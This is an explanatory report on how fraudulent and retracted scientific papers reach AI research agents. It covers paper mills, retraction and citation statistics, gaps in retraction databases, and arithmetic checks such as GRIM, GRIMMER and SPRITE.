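# Protecting AI research agents from fraudulent and retracted science

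## What is fraudulent science, and how does it reach an AI research agent?

Fraudulent science is published research that deliberately misreports what its authors did or found. It appears in the same journals and databases as sound work and looks much like it, and editors, reviewers and readers often miss it for years. Many of those readers are now AI systems, including research agents, which search for, read and combine scientific papers over several steps to answer a question or write a review. A research agent works from whatever the literature contains, including invented data, papers written for sale and papers that journals have since retracted.

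### Fraud, error and retraction

Fabrication means making up data or results, such as measurements on patients who were never enrolled. Falsification means distorting real work by changing values, editing images or dropping results that spoil the conclusion. Definitions of research misconduct usually also include plagiarism, which deceives readers about who did the work even when the data are good. Honest errors, such as a mislabelled cell line or a mistake in the analysis code, can make a paper just as wrong, but they involve no intent to deceive and are not misconduct.

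A paper mill is a business that produces manuscripts, often fabricated, and sells the manuscripts or places on their author lists. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how mills produce papers in bulk, probably from templates of ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms change. The resulting papers can include invented experiments, incorrect reagents and reused or doctored figures. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that the Estonian outlet Novaator, as an experiment, bought a co-author's place on a finished paper for 800 US dollars. The deal took 20 days and a short exchange on WhatsApp.

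Mills also need somewhere to publish. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong et al., PNAS, 2025) distinguishes mills from brokers, who connect the producers of fraudulent papers with publishers, and from predatory journals, which apply no quality control to submissions. The researchers followed one business, the Academic Research and Development Association, whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. One of the listed journals, devoted to HIV/AIDS care, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After the citation index Scopus dropped some of these journals, the business replaced them on its website with new ones.

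Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, for fraud, error or another reason. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached. While a case is undecided, the journal can publish an expression of concern, a notice that the paper is in doubt. The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which presents a report of November 2026, recommends that editors judge a paper's integrity separately from any misconduct investigation, in which the author's institution weighs intent and blame. The editors' question is more useful to a research agent, because an agent that pools a trial's results needs to know whether the numbers are reliable. A wrong number does the same damage to the answer whether its author was dishonest or careless.

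"Retracted" and "fraudulent" therefore overlap only in part, and many entries in retraction records have nothing to do with fraud. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), a study of highly cited scientists, began with 55,237 database items and kept 39,468. It excluded items that were not retractions, retractions clearly not due to author error, papers that journals had republished, and items it could not match to Scopus. It warns against assuming misconduct even in the remaining cases.

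Much apparent fraud never leads to a retraction. Richardson and colleagues assembled 2,213 papers that share images with other papers. An image that appears in two supposedly separate experiments implies that the studies did not happen as described, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers.

The stated reasons for a retraction don't settle what went wrong, either. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. Daily Baltic reports that about seven in ten notices cited problems with peer review and under 2% of cases involved direct authorship misconduct. Sokolov does not conclude that authorship is rarely sold, since sales take place in private conversations and publishers can usually document only what they can prove.

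### How a research agent works

Commercial research agents include OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit. They differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that designs are converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

The loop starts with a query, such as whether a certain drug lowers mortality in sepsis. The agent splits the query into smaller questions that a search engine can handle. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), the agent can run independent sub-questions in parallel, run them in sequence when each depends on the previous answer, or explore a tree of possible paths and abandon the poor ones.

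Retrieval is the step in which the system fetches documents and places them before the language model, the component that reads and writes text. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the machinery to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent repeats these actions until it has a pool of documents *D*, and then writes a report *r* from the query *q* and that pool:

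*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

Here *f* is the language model. This minimal design does not record whether a journal has retracted a document. A warning reaches the model only if it appears in a title, a snippet or the fetched text.

An AI research agent may read more selectively than its finished report suggests. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent that research groups can run on their own machines. It retrieves roughly 100 candidate papers, picks 25 to 30 to read in full, and then writes notes, an outline and the sections of the report. It keeps a list of sub-questions, marks each as open, resolved or unresolvable, and can add new ones when a paper raises them. It also records with each citation whether it read the full text, the abstract or a snippet. This record is useful because many signs of fabrication are in tables and figures that an abstract leaves out.

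Synthesis turns the notes into a report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* evaluates such reports on factual grounding in the pool *D*, consistency across sources and completeness. These are sensible goals, but a report that faithfully repeats a fabricated trial from *D* still counts as well grounded. Checking consistency offers some protection when a fake contradicts sound studies, but little when several papers from the same mill agree with each other.

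### Where a bad paper gets in

One route is the model's training data, which can include scientific papers, abstracts and press reports. If a journal retracts a paper after training ends, the retraction does not change what the model has already learned. Models often fail to recognise earlier retractions too. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 72B each wrongly described more than 80% of them as not retracted. Because the April 2026 study tested only offline models, it does not show how well agents that search would do.

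This route may also reinforce itself. Reese Richardson, the lead author of the PNAS study, worries in Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise* that nobody knows which papers will be used to train future models, and that people will then use those models to write more papers.

Retrieval is the most direct route. A mill paper about a drug and a disease matches a query about them, and ranking by relevance does not filter it out. Fabricated data can also reach an agent indirectly. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* points out that software scans the literature automatically to build databases for drug development and diagnostics, and that researchers combine studies in systematic reviews. Fabricated data can enter both, so an agent that cites only a respectable review may still repeat a mill's numbers without seeing the original paper.

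The remaining route is a file that the user uploads. If the journal retracts the paper after the user has saved the PDF, the notice appears on the journal's website but the user's copy doesn't change. An agent that only summarises the file won't see the notice unless someone tells it, or builds it, to look the paper up.

An agent that looks up retraction notices will miss bad papers that don't have one yet. Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news report on the National Academies' recommendations. Journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem, so it is unknown how much of that time they spend on the decision. Informal warnings often come earlier. On PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, 20,784 papers had drawn comments before they were retracted. The median gap between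 the first comment and the retraction was 10 months, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. The National Academies want journals to resolve most cases within 25 weeks of an editor learning of a concern. Even if journals met that target, an agent that trusted every paper without a notice would still accept bad papers that nobody had complained about.

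### How many papers journals retract

Retraction Watch, a non-profit group that tracks retractions, maintains the database that much of this research relies on. In June 2025, Scancar and colleagues found 64,457 records in it, including expressions of concern, corrections and reinstated papers, which they had to remove before using the data. In late August 2026, Retraction Watch put the number of retractions at over 66,000. RetractBASE is a broader database that draws on many bibliographic sources, and its *2025 Annual report* counts more than 130,000 records of retracted or withdrawn publications since 2000. Anyone comparing these totals has to check what each one includes.

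These numbers are small relative to the whole literature. Journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year, by Sokolov's figure. He aptly calls this a measure of "cleanup", since a retraction requires a bad paper, a person who notices it and a journal that acts. The count can therefore rise because fraud has grown or because somebody has started looking.

One publisher's investigation can evidently change the global retraction count, and Hindawi is the clearest case. After the American publisher Wiley acquired Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles and shut 19 journals over two years, as Scancar and colleagues recount. The Conversation's *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research* puts the total above 11,300. For comparison, journals worldwide retracted just over 10,000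 articles in all of 2023, a record at the time according to the Hamburg university of technology, TUHH (2026). The Hindawi papers were just as unreliable before Wiley investigated, when they added nothing to the retraction count.

In a smaller clean-up, the journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid investigations into suspected paper mill activity and other concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Richardson and colleagues find that journals now publish retraction notices mainly in batches of more than ten.

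A low retraction count can also be a bad sign. In the same study, some journals had retracted over 10% of their papers on certain cancer-related and RNA topics, while others had retracted almost none on the same topics, far fewer than the authors expected. An agent that treated few retractions as a mark of quality could favour the journals that investigate least.

### How many bad papers there are

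To estimate how common fraud is, researchers have to look for cases that no journal has acted on. The most quoted figure comes from Adam Day, who runs Clear Skies, a London company that makes tools for spotting fake papers. Day estimated that as many as 2% of the several million scientific works published in 2022 came from paper mills, and that the share in biology and medicine was closer to 3%.

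The estimate comes from Day's software, the Papermill Alarm, which measures how similar a paper's title and abstract are to those of known mill papers (The Publication Plan, 2023). Day relates the method to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Mills that reuse templates produce papers in a recognisable style, but an honest author can also write a formulaic abstract, so resemblance is not proof. The estimate also depends on where Day draws the line between mill-like and normal papers.

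Three measures describe how well any such line works. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bad papers that a check flags. Specificity is the share of sound papers that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of its flags that are correct. A flag is a warning that a paper needs checking, not a finding of misconduct.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common bad papers are. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a share *p* of bad papers, it is

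PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

If 30 of 1,000 papers come from paper mills, a hypothetical check with 90% sensitivity and specificity catches 27 of them but also flags 97 of the 970 sound papers, so only 22% of its 124 flags are correct. Raising specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms to about 10 and raises the share of correct flags to 74%. The flag rate also differs from the prevalence rate, since the 90% check flags 12.4% of papers when only 3% come from mills. Scancar and colleagues' screen flagged about 10% of cancer papers, and that figure is likewise a flag rate, not a prevalence rate.

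Other methods give different estimates. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014, in which 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images and at least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. They also cite a 2002 survey of scientists with US government health funding, in which 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career researchers admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years. Such surveys count researchers rather than papers, and they rely on dishonest people to answer honestly, a hope that the research-integrity investigator James Heathers calls "pretty naive" in Retraction Watch's *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake, suggests study*.

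Heathers's estimate that one in seven papers is fake combines 12 earlier analyses, which covered different fields and used different tools and sets of papers. He calls the exercise "wildly nonsystematic", which seems fair. Wiley's detection tool also flags up to one in seven manuscripts, but that figure isn't comparable because it covers submissions, many of which the publisher may never print.

Day's 3% is probably the most usable figure for biomedicine, though it is only an estimate. Even his lower figure of 2% for all of science is ten times the annual retraction rate. This comparison is rough, since each year's retractions include honest errors and cover papers from many earlier years, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain after considerable correction.

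### How fast organised fraud is growing

The PNAS study gives the best available picture of the trend. Richardson and colleagues merged several expert-compiled lists into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers and found that the number of such papers had been doubling every 1.5 years. Retractions had been doubling every 3.3 years, and all scientific publications every 15 years. Over a decade, those rates would multiply suspected mill papers about a hundredfold and retractions about eightfold, and increase the whole literature by about 60%.

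The hundredfold figure is an uncertain basis for projections. The paper cautions that changes in detection effort could create a false trend, and that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only now be coming to light. It also reports that experts agree the vast majority of mill papers remain undetected, so any growth rate calculated from the detected ones could be too high or too low.

Their evidence of organisation is stronger, because it does not depend on knowing the total. They used a statistical test to find editors at the journal PLOS ONE who had accepted later-retracted or publicly criticised papers more often than chance would explain, or whose own submissions kept going to such editors. They identified 45 people, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. Of the 45, 25 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted.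 The papers with shared images formed clusters, nearly all of them concentrated in a few years and a few publishers, as one would expect if mills place their papers in batches.

Countermeasures are smaller in scale than the fraud. The major citation indexes Scopus and Web of Science each remove on the order of a hundred journals a year, while about ten times as many journals publish articles suspected of coming from paper mills.

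Even if only a few per cent of papers are fraudulent, an agent can easily read one. If an agent reads 25 to 30 biomedical papers in full, as MuninAI does, and they are a random draw from a literature in which 3% of papers come from mills, the chance that at least one came from a mill is 53% for 25 papers (1 − 0.97²⁵) and 60% for 30.

An agent's risk of retrieving fraudulent papers varies greatly with the question it is asked. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring subfields of RNA biology and found that the retraction rate was about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked near 4% for papers on microRNAs in cancer. Retraction rates reflect scrutiny as well as fraud, so they also checked how often journals had published ordinary corrections. That rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.5% in every subfield, which suggests that readers scrutinised them all about equally.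 The difference in retractions therefore probably reflects a real difference in what was published, and an agent asked about microRNAs in cancer is searching a much more contaminated literature than one asked about CRISPR.

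## How often is retracted work still cited, and why does the warning get lost?

Papers are cited less after they are retracted, but many are still cited for years, and few of the citing papers mention the retraction. A research agent that reads these later papers will usually see the retracted claim without a warning.

A post-retraction citation is one that appears after the journal has retracted the cited paper. Researchers differ on when to start counting. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) starts counting in the calendar year after the retraction, because authors may have submitted the citing paper before the notice came out. In medical journals, the median time from submission to publication is 224 days.

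### What a retraction does to citations

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their controls. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later, a total drop of about 64% (1 − 0.47/1.3). *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) quotes a similar drop of 60% from previous research. The retracted papers still received about two citations each in the second year after retraction.

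Retracted papers vary widely around these averages, with most cited rarely after retraction and a few cited heavily. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. Just over half, 212, were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. The 397 papers had 2,210 such citations in total, but the median was one, and a single paper accounted for 637.

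Well-known papers seem to lose more citations after retraction. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, compared retracted papers with matched controls and found that the more citations a paper had before retraction, the further its citations fell. Retractions of highly cited papers also drew more public attention, which may explain the larger drop. However, *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) finds that retracted articles with frequent news mentions gained more citations afterwards than articles with none. Some of those citations probably come from authors criticising the work.

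A late notice may have very little effect on citations. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a preprint on 172 clinical trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of them, attached expressions of concern to 38 and other notices to 41, and left 70 unmarked. Citations followed much the same pattern with or without a notice, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication. The notices came an average of five years after publication, about when citations were peaking. Jodi Schneider, the co-author of the PubMed study, doubts that the result generalises, and Mohasel Arjomandi's much larger comparison is a better guide to the average retraction.

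Although each retracted paper loses citations, the number of papers that cite retracted work has grown. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 biomedical articles that cited already retracted papers in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. By their counts, the share of all biomedical articles that did so rose from 0.18% to 1.4%, although their abstract gives 1.69% for 2024. Much of the increase may reflect the larger number of retracted papers, especially after the Hindawi retractions. Mohasel Arjomandi's estimate of about 0.5% is lower, but it is an average over 2000 to 2023 and relies on references that publishers deposit openly.

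### How often authors mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider began with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. From a May 2019 snapshot of open-access articles, they extracted 13,252 citation contexts, each a sentence or table cell that cited one of these papers after its retraction. They searched these contexts and the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", looked for references to the retraction notice, and reviewed the matches by hand.

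They found that 722 of the contexts (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Because one article can cite the same paper several times, they also counted each pair of citing and cited papers once, and found an acknowledgement in 422 of 9,405 pairs (4.5%). Both figures are close to the usual summary of "about one in twenty". The true share could be somewhat higher, because a keyword search misses authors who criticise a paper in other words.

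Newer evidence is limited. Gracia had an AI model read a sample of later citations and could confirm 24. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The exercise failed a quality check Gracia had set in advance, so these citations are only examples and cannot be used to estimate a reliable rate.

Rates differ widely between fields and between obscure and famous papers. The table shows some of the earlier results that Hsiao and Schneider collected.

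| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share that mention the retraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 54 papers on radiology imaging | 559 | 1.1% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 47 radiation oncology papers | 407 | 6.6% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| 20 papers by Scott Reuben | 267 | 25.8% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, citations from 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

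How well known a retraction is seems to matter more than the paper's field. Wakefield's paper, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, is one of the best-known retracted papers in medicine. The *Lancet* retracted part of it in 2004 and the rest in 2010. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020) found that its yearly citations kept rising, but that a growing share mentioned the retraction. An agent that used citation counts as a sign of quality would mistake this criticism for support.

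The reason for a retraction affects how much harm an uncritical citation does. *Post retraction citations in context* examines citations of a 2007 paper on gels that release drugs in the eye. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 for plagiarism, but all 15 of the later citations the researchers could read, from 2015 and 2016, treated its findings as valid. If the copied material was sound, the citing authors credited the wrong people but may have repeated a correct result, whereas a result based on invented data has no support.

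### When citing a retracted paper is reasonable

Authors who acknowledge a retraction often have a good reason to cite the paper. In Hsiao and Schneider's 722 contexts, such authors most commonly cited it as related work or as an example of problematic science. Others explained why they had left it out of a review, tried to reproduce it, or warned that an earlier review had included it. Mohasel Arjomandi found that reviews made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, but only 12% of those with none. Journals almost never retracted these reviews later, so a long list of retracted references is weak evidence of whether a review is sound.

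Some results in a retracted paper can also remain valid. In 2014, researchers asked *Molecular Cell* to retract their 2009 paper on microRNA after they discovered that an outside laboratory had mishandled materials and manipulated images. That laboratory had run only some of the experiments, so the others may have been sound. A later author could reasonably rely on them, but should say which ones and why. Readers seldom get that explanation, because about 95% of later citations don't mention the retraction.

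Many of the silent citations are also fairly superficial. About 61% of the post-retraction citation contexts Hsiao and Schneider studied were in introductions or discussions, and only 5% were in methods sections. An author who mentions a retracted finding as background may still have done a sound experiment, but readers can pick up the false claim from the background sentence.

### How one falsified trial kept spreading

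In December 2005, Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues published a randomised trial in the journal *Chest*, reporting that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation and improved exercise capacity in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). *Chest* retracted the paper in October 2008, after Matsuyama's university found that he had falsified data. By the end of 2019, the paper had 148 known citations, 116 of them from after the retraction.

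Hsiao and Schneider recount how researchers tracked later citations of a retracted paper about a trial. Of the 112 citations the researchers could examine, only 5 mentioned the retraction, and 3 of those came from members of the tracking team. Another 44 described the trial's methods or results without any warning.

The researchers then examined 161 citations to 35 of the papers that had described Matsuyama's trial uncritically. In 23 of the 161, the authors appeared to rely on information from the trial without citing the trial itself.

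One 2012 review, by Giudetti and Cagnazzo, was the source for 18 of the 23. It presented detailed results from the falsified trial and concluded that omega-3 supplements were particularly beneficial in COPD. In 2018 Nordgren and colleagues, who were studying how lungs repair themselves after exposure to dust, cited that review to support the statement that diets high in omega-3 may help people with asthma and COPD. The 2018 paper doesn't cite Matsuyama's trial itself, so checking its references against a list of retractions would not reveal the problem. A reader or an agent would have to trace the claim through the review to the original data.

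The claim also reached people outside research. An Irish nutrition shop told athletes that omega-3 fats might help them recover from illness, based on a different review that had cited the trial. By 2020 nobody had published a high-quality trial of the same question, so authors who wanted evidence on omega-3 in COPD had no better study to cite. This is probably one reason the falsified trial continued to be cited.

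### How a retraction notice travels, and where it gets lost

The warning starts on the publisher's website, where the journal posts a notice and should also mark the paper. In 2020, twelve years after the retraction, no PDF or web version of the full text of Matsuyama's trial was marked as retracted. The notice's heading left out the trial's title. A search for that title on ScienceDirect, the publisher's platform, listed the trial first and the notice 82nd of 194 results.

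Some publishers take papers down entirely. The computing society ACM keeps removed articles in a "dark archive", and *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that the articles' records may no longer be publicly accessible. A reader with an old copy may have no public page to check.

The publisher should next report the retraction to Crossref, where most scholarly publishers register their papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs). Other services can get the retraction automatically from Crossref's records, but only if the publisher has reported it. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref with Retraction Watch and two commercial citation indexes, Scopus and Web of Science. As of April 2023, 49,924 DOIs were listed as retracted in at least one of the four, and the records conflicted for 10,512 of these (21%). Among the listed DOIs that each database covered, the retraction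 mark was missing for 32% in Scopus, 7% in Crossref and 4% in Web of Science.

Some of these disagreements come from labelling errors. Schneider and colleagues examined 201 items by hand and found 115 retracted papers and 59 retraction notices that a database had mislabelled as retracted papers. The 32% for Scopus therefore probably overstates how many warnings it lacks. The mislabelling also means that an agent that discards everything marked "retracted" could discard the notice that explains what went wrong.

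Retraction labels can also disappear. The University of Illinois page for *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) lists a dataset of DOIs that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024. Some of those labels may have been removed to correct errors.

Retraction Watch's curators, by contrast, read the notices themselves. The Retraction Watch database has been free to reuse since September 2023 (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024, *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*). In an undated comparison, Tesseract Academy counted 1,798 papers that Retraction Watch lists as retracted but Crossref does not, and 20,458 that Crossref marks as retracted but Retraction Watch lacks. The second figure may include many mislabelled notices, so it is a poor estimate of how many retractions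 Retraction Watch misses.

PubMed flagged 88.8% of the retracted papers in Retraction Watch that have a PubMed number, according to Mohasel Arjomandi. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since he compared PubMed's annual file for 2026 with a Retraction Watch copy from October 30, 2026. Retraction Watch also lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed flagged. Three quarters of those had notices from 2024 or later, which suggests that Retraction Watch's curators have a backlog. An agent that checks only one of the two databases will therefore miss some retractions.

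Citation indexes and academic search engines draw on such records, with uneven results. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample, which suggests it covers older retractions well. But the sample came from Retraction Watch, so the result doesn't measure how well OpenAlex flags retractions that Retraction Watch lacks. Salami and colleagues compared 11 databases, covering 85,392 items, and found low agreement on which publications were retracted, according to the abstract reproduced by Price (2024), in *Research Article*.

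Reference managers, the programs in which researchers store papers and build bibliographies, can warn authors shortly before they cite a retracted paper. Zotero has displayed warnings from the Retraction Watch database since 2019. In *Retracted articles*, a discussion on Zotero's forum, a user suspects that Zotero flags only papers in that database, and gives an example of a paper that both the publisher and Crossref mark as retracted. If the user is right, Zotero will miss any retraction that the database lacks.

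Finally, the warning can be missing from stored copies, such as saved PDFs and, on a much larger scale, collections of text for training language models. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. This may be one reason the language models that Thelwall tested recognised so few retracted papers.

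### What publishers are supposed to do

In 2024 the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) issued a recommended practice, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (CREC). It covers how publishers and databases should communicate a retraction, and leaves the decision to retract to editors. Under CREC, publishers should issue the notice as a separate, free-to-read document with its own DOI, and link the notice and the paper to each other. They should also put "RETRACTED:" in front of the paper's title, mark the web page and the PDF, and send the updated information to services such as Crossref. Databases that receive the information should display it and keep it current.

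The title prefix is probably the most useful of these measures for an AI system, because it appears with the title in search results and reference lists. Thelwall's benchmark set of supposedly sound papers included three retracted articles, all with titles beginning "RETRACTED:". When given the full texts, the three models he tested recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but the same models did far worse on his high-profile retractions, for which they were given only titles and abstracts.

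Database comparisons measure compliance only indirectly and partially. The 2023 figures from Schneider and colleagues predate CREC, so they show the problem NISO was trying to solve. If Tesseract Academy's count is roughly current, the 1,798 papers without a Crossref mark are about 3% of the retracted papers in Retraction Watch. That would mean most publishers report their retractions, but the percentage would not show whether they also mark the PDF, link the notice or do any of this promptly. Following CREC cannot remove copies that people and companies have already made.

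### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is maintained separately from the journals that retract papers, so retraction warnings can fail to reach it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, identified 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition and examined each page's revision history. Editors had added 51.5% of the citations before the retraction, 20.1% afterwards without an adequate warning, and 28.4% with the retraction noted from the start.

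The first two groups make up the 71.6% that the researchers classed as needing repair. Editors added most of those citations before the journal retracted the paper, and nobody updated the page when the retraction came. The median time to a correction was 3.68 years.

For that figure, Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if it was removed or given a visible warning in the main text. RetractionBot, a program that looks for retracted papers on Wikipedia, adds its warnings to the reference section, where many readers won't see them. Someone who checked the references could therefore learn of a retraction sooner than the median suggests.

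Editors corrected citations faster when RetractionBot had flagged them. They were also faster when the cited paper was open access or had drawn attention on Twitter before its retraction. These are associations, but a flag plausibly helps because it tells editors where to look. Citations of papers with many academic citations took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitated to challenge a source that seemed authoritative. Researchers seem to behave differently, since Memon and colleagues found that citations declined most steeply for highly cited papers.

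Wikipedia pages that cited retracted papers without a warning in the text had received more than 250 million views by October 2024. Certainly fewer people read a false claim, because not everyone who opens a page reaches the sentence that cites the retracted paper. The researchers also based this estimate on a simple keyword search, which is less accurate than their main analysis. But search engines and language models commonly use Wikipedia as a source, so an uncorrected sentence can reach people who never open the page.

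## Which reported numbers are arithmetically impossible?

Some problems are visible long before a journal retracts a paper, because the paper's numbers contradict each other. Forensic statistics tests whether reported numbers could have come from the study described. The simplest tests need only the summary statistics in the paper, such as means, standard deviations and p-values, so anyone who has the paper can run them without the raw data.

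### GRIM: checking a mean

James Heathers and Nick Brown introduced the granularity-related inconsistency of means (GRIM) test in *The GRIM Test*. It applies to data recorded as whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Whole numbers add up to a whole number, so the mean of *n* of them must equal some whole number *S* divided by *n*.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question in whole numbers, with a mean of 5.19. Their answers would have to add up to about 28 × 5.19 = 145.32, so the closest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18, and 146/28 rounds to 5.21. No set of 28 whole numbers has a mean that rounds to 5.19, so either the mean, the sample size or the description of the data is wrong.

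The general rule allows for rounding. If *M* is a mean printed to two decimals, the total *S* must satisfy

*n*(*M* − 0.005) ≤ *S* < *n*(*M* + 0.005)

In the example, *S* would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46, and there is no whole number in that range.

The range is 0.01 × *n* wide, so GRIM stops working for larger samples. With 28 people the range is 0.28 wide and usually misses every whole number. With 100 people it is 1 wide, so it always contains a whole number and every mean passes. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, puts the chance that a randomly invented two-decimal mean fails at 1 − *n*/100. That is 90% for 10 people, 72% for 28, 50% for 50 and 1% for 99. A mean reported to only one decimal always passes once *n* reaches 10. GRIM is therefore of little use for trials with hundreds of patients in each group.

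### GRIMMER: checking a standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual values spread around their mean. Jordan Anaya extended GRIM to SDs after listing the possible data sets for many sample sizes by computer and noticing that their variances, the squares of the SDs, follow repeating patterns. A little algebra leads to the same kind of check. The usual formula for the SD of a sample can be rearranged to give the sum of the squared values:

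Σ*x*² = (*n* − 1) × SD² + *n* × *M*²

If the data are whole numbers, the sum of their squares, Σ*x*², must also be a whole number. It must be odd when the sum Σ*x* is odd and even when Σ*x* is even, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even.

A paper might report a mean of 3.45 and an SD of 1.21 for 20 whole-number responses. The mean passes GRIM, since 69/20 is exactly 3.45. An SD that rounds to 1.21 is between 1.205 and 1.215, which puts the sum of squares between 265.64 and 266.10. The sum of squares must be a whole number, so it would have to be 266. But whole numbers with an odd sum, here 69, also have an odd sum of squares, so the reported SD is impossible. The nearest possible SDs are 1.19, from a sum of squares of 265, and 1.23, from 267.

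GRIMMER can catch errors that GRIM misses, but its power depends on both the sample size and the SD. In Anaya's simulations, SDs above 2 always pass once the sample size exceeds 50. When the SD is below 1, GRIMMER still rejects 56% of randomly chosen values at a sample size of 99, where GRIM rejects 1%.

### SPRITE: rebuilding the data

GRIM and GRIMMER ignore the limits of the response scale. If ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and their mean is 1.5, the most spread-out answers possible are one 5, one 2 and eight 1s, which give an SD of 1.27. Any larger SD is impossible, even if whole numbers outside the scale could produce it.

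SPRITE, which Heathers, Anaya and colleagues describe in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, takes these limits into account. It searches for data sets that match a reported mean, SD, sample size and range:

1. Build a random set of *n* values within the range that has the reported mean.
2. Pick two values, and raise one by 1 while lowering the other by 1. The mean stays the same, but the SD rises if the values move apart and falls if they move together.
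3. Keep making changes that bring the SD closer to the reported one, without leaving the range.
4. Stop when the SD matches after rounding, or when the search reaches a preset limit.

Repeating the search from new starting points usually produces several different data sets. For the 20 people above, SPRITE could start from eleven 3s and nine 4s, which have the right mean but an SD of only 0.51. Changing two of the 3s into a 2 and a 4 raises the SD to 0.60. After more steps it could reach one 1, four 2s, four 3s, seven 4s and four 5s, an unremarkable set of answers with an SD of 1.19. It could never reach an SD of 1.21, because each step changes the sum of squares by an even number.

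SPRITE is most useful when numbers are possible but odd. Heathers and colleagues applied it to a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink, in which 45 schoolchildren took a mean of 19.4 carrots with an SD of 19.9. Every data set that fitted these figures had at least one child taking 41 or more carrots. If the maximum was 41, nearly every child had to take either none or 41. A more natural spread required some children to take even more.

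The critics reported this and other problems to the journal in March 2017. A correction in February 2018 explained that the "carrots" were matchsticks, each a quarter of a carrot, which makes the large numbers believable. It also changed every mean in the table and the ages of the children. The journal later retracted the paper, citing a problem with its funding statement. SPRITE had detected a real defect in the paper, but at least part of it arose because the paper omitted that the carrots were matchsticks.

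Another Wansink paper contains two figures that cannot both be correct. Men reportedly rated steak as a comfort food at 3.2 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 77% of them gave it a 4 or a 5. The lowest mean possible with that percentage is about 3.3, which would require all of those men to choose 4 and everyone else to choose 1.

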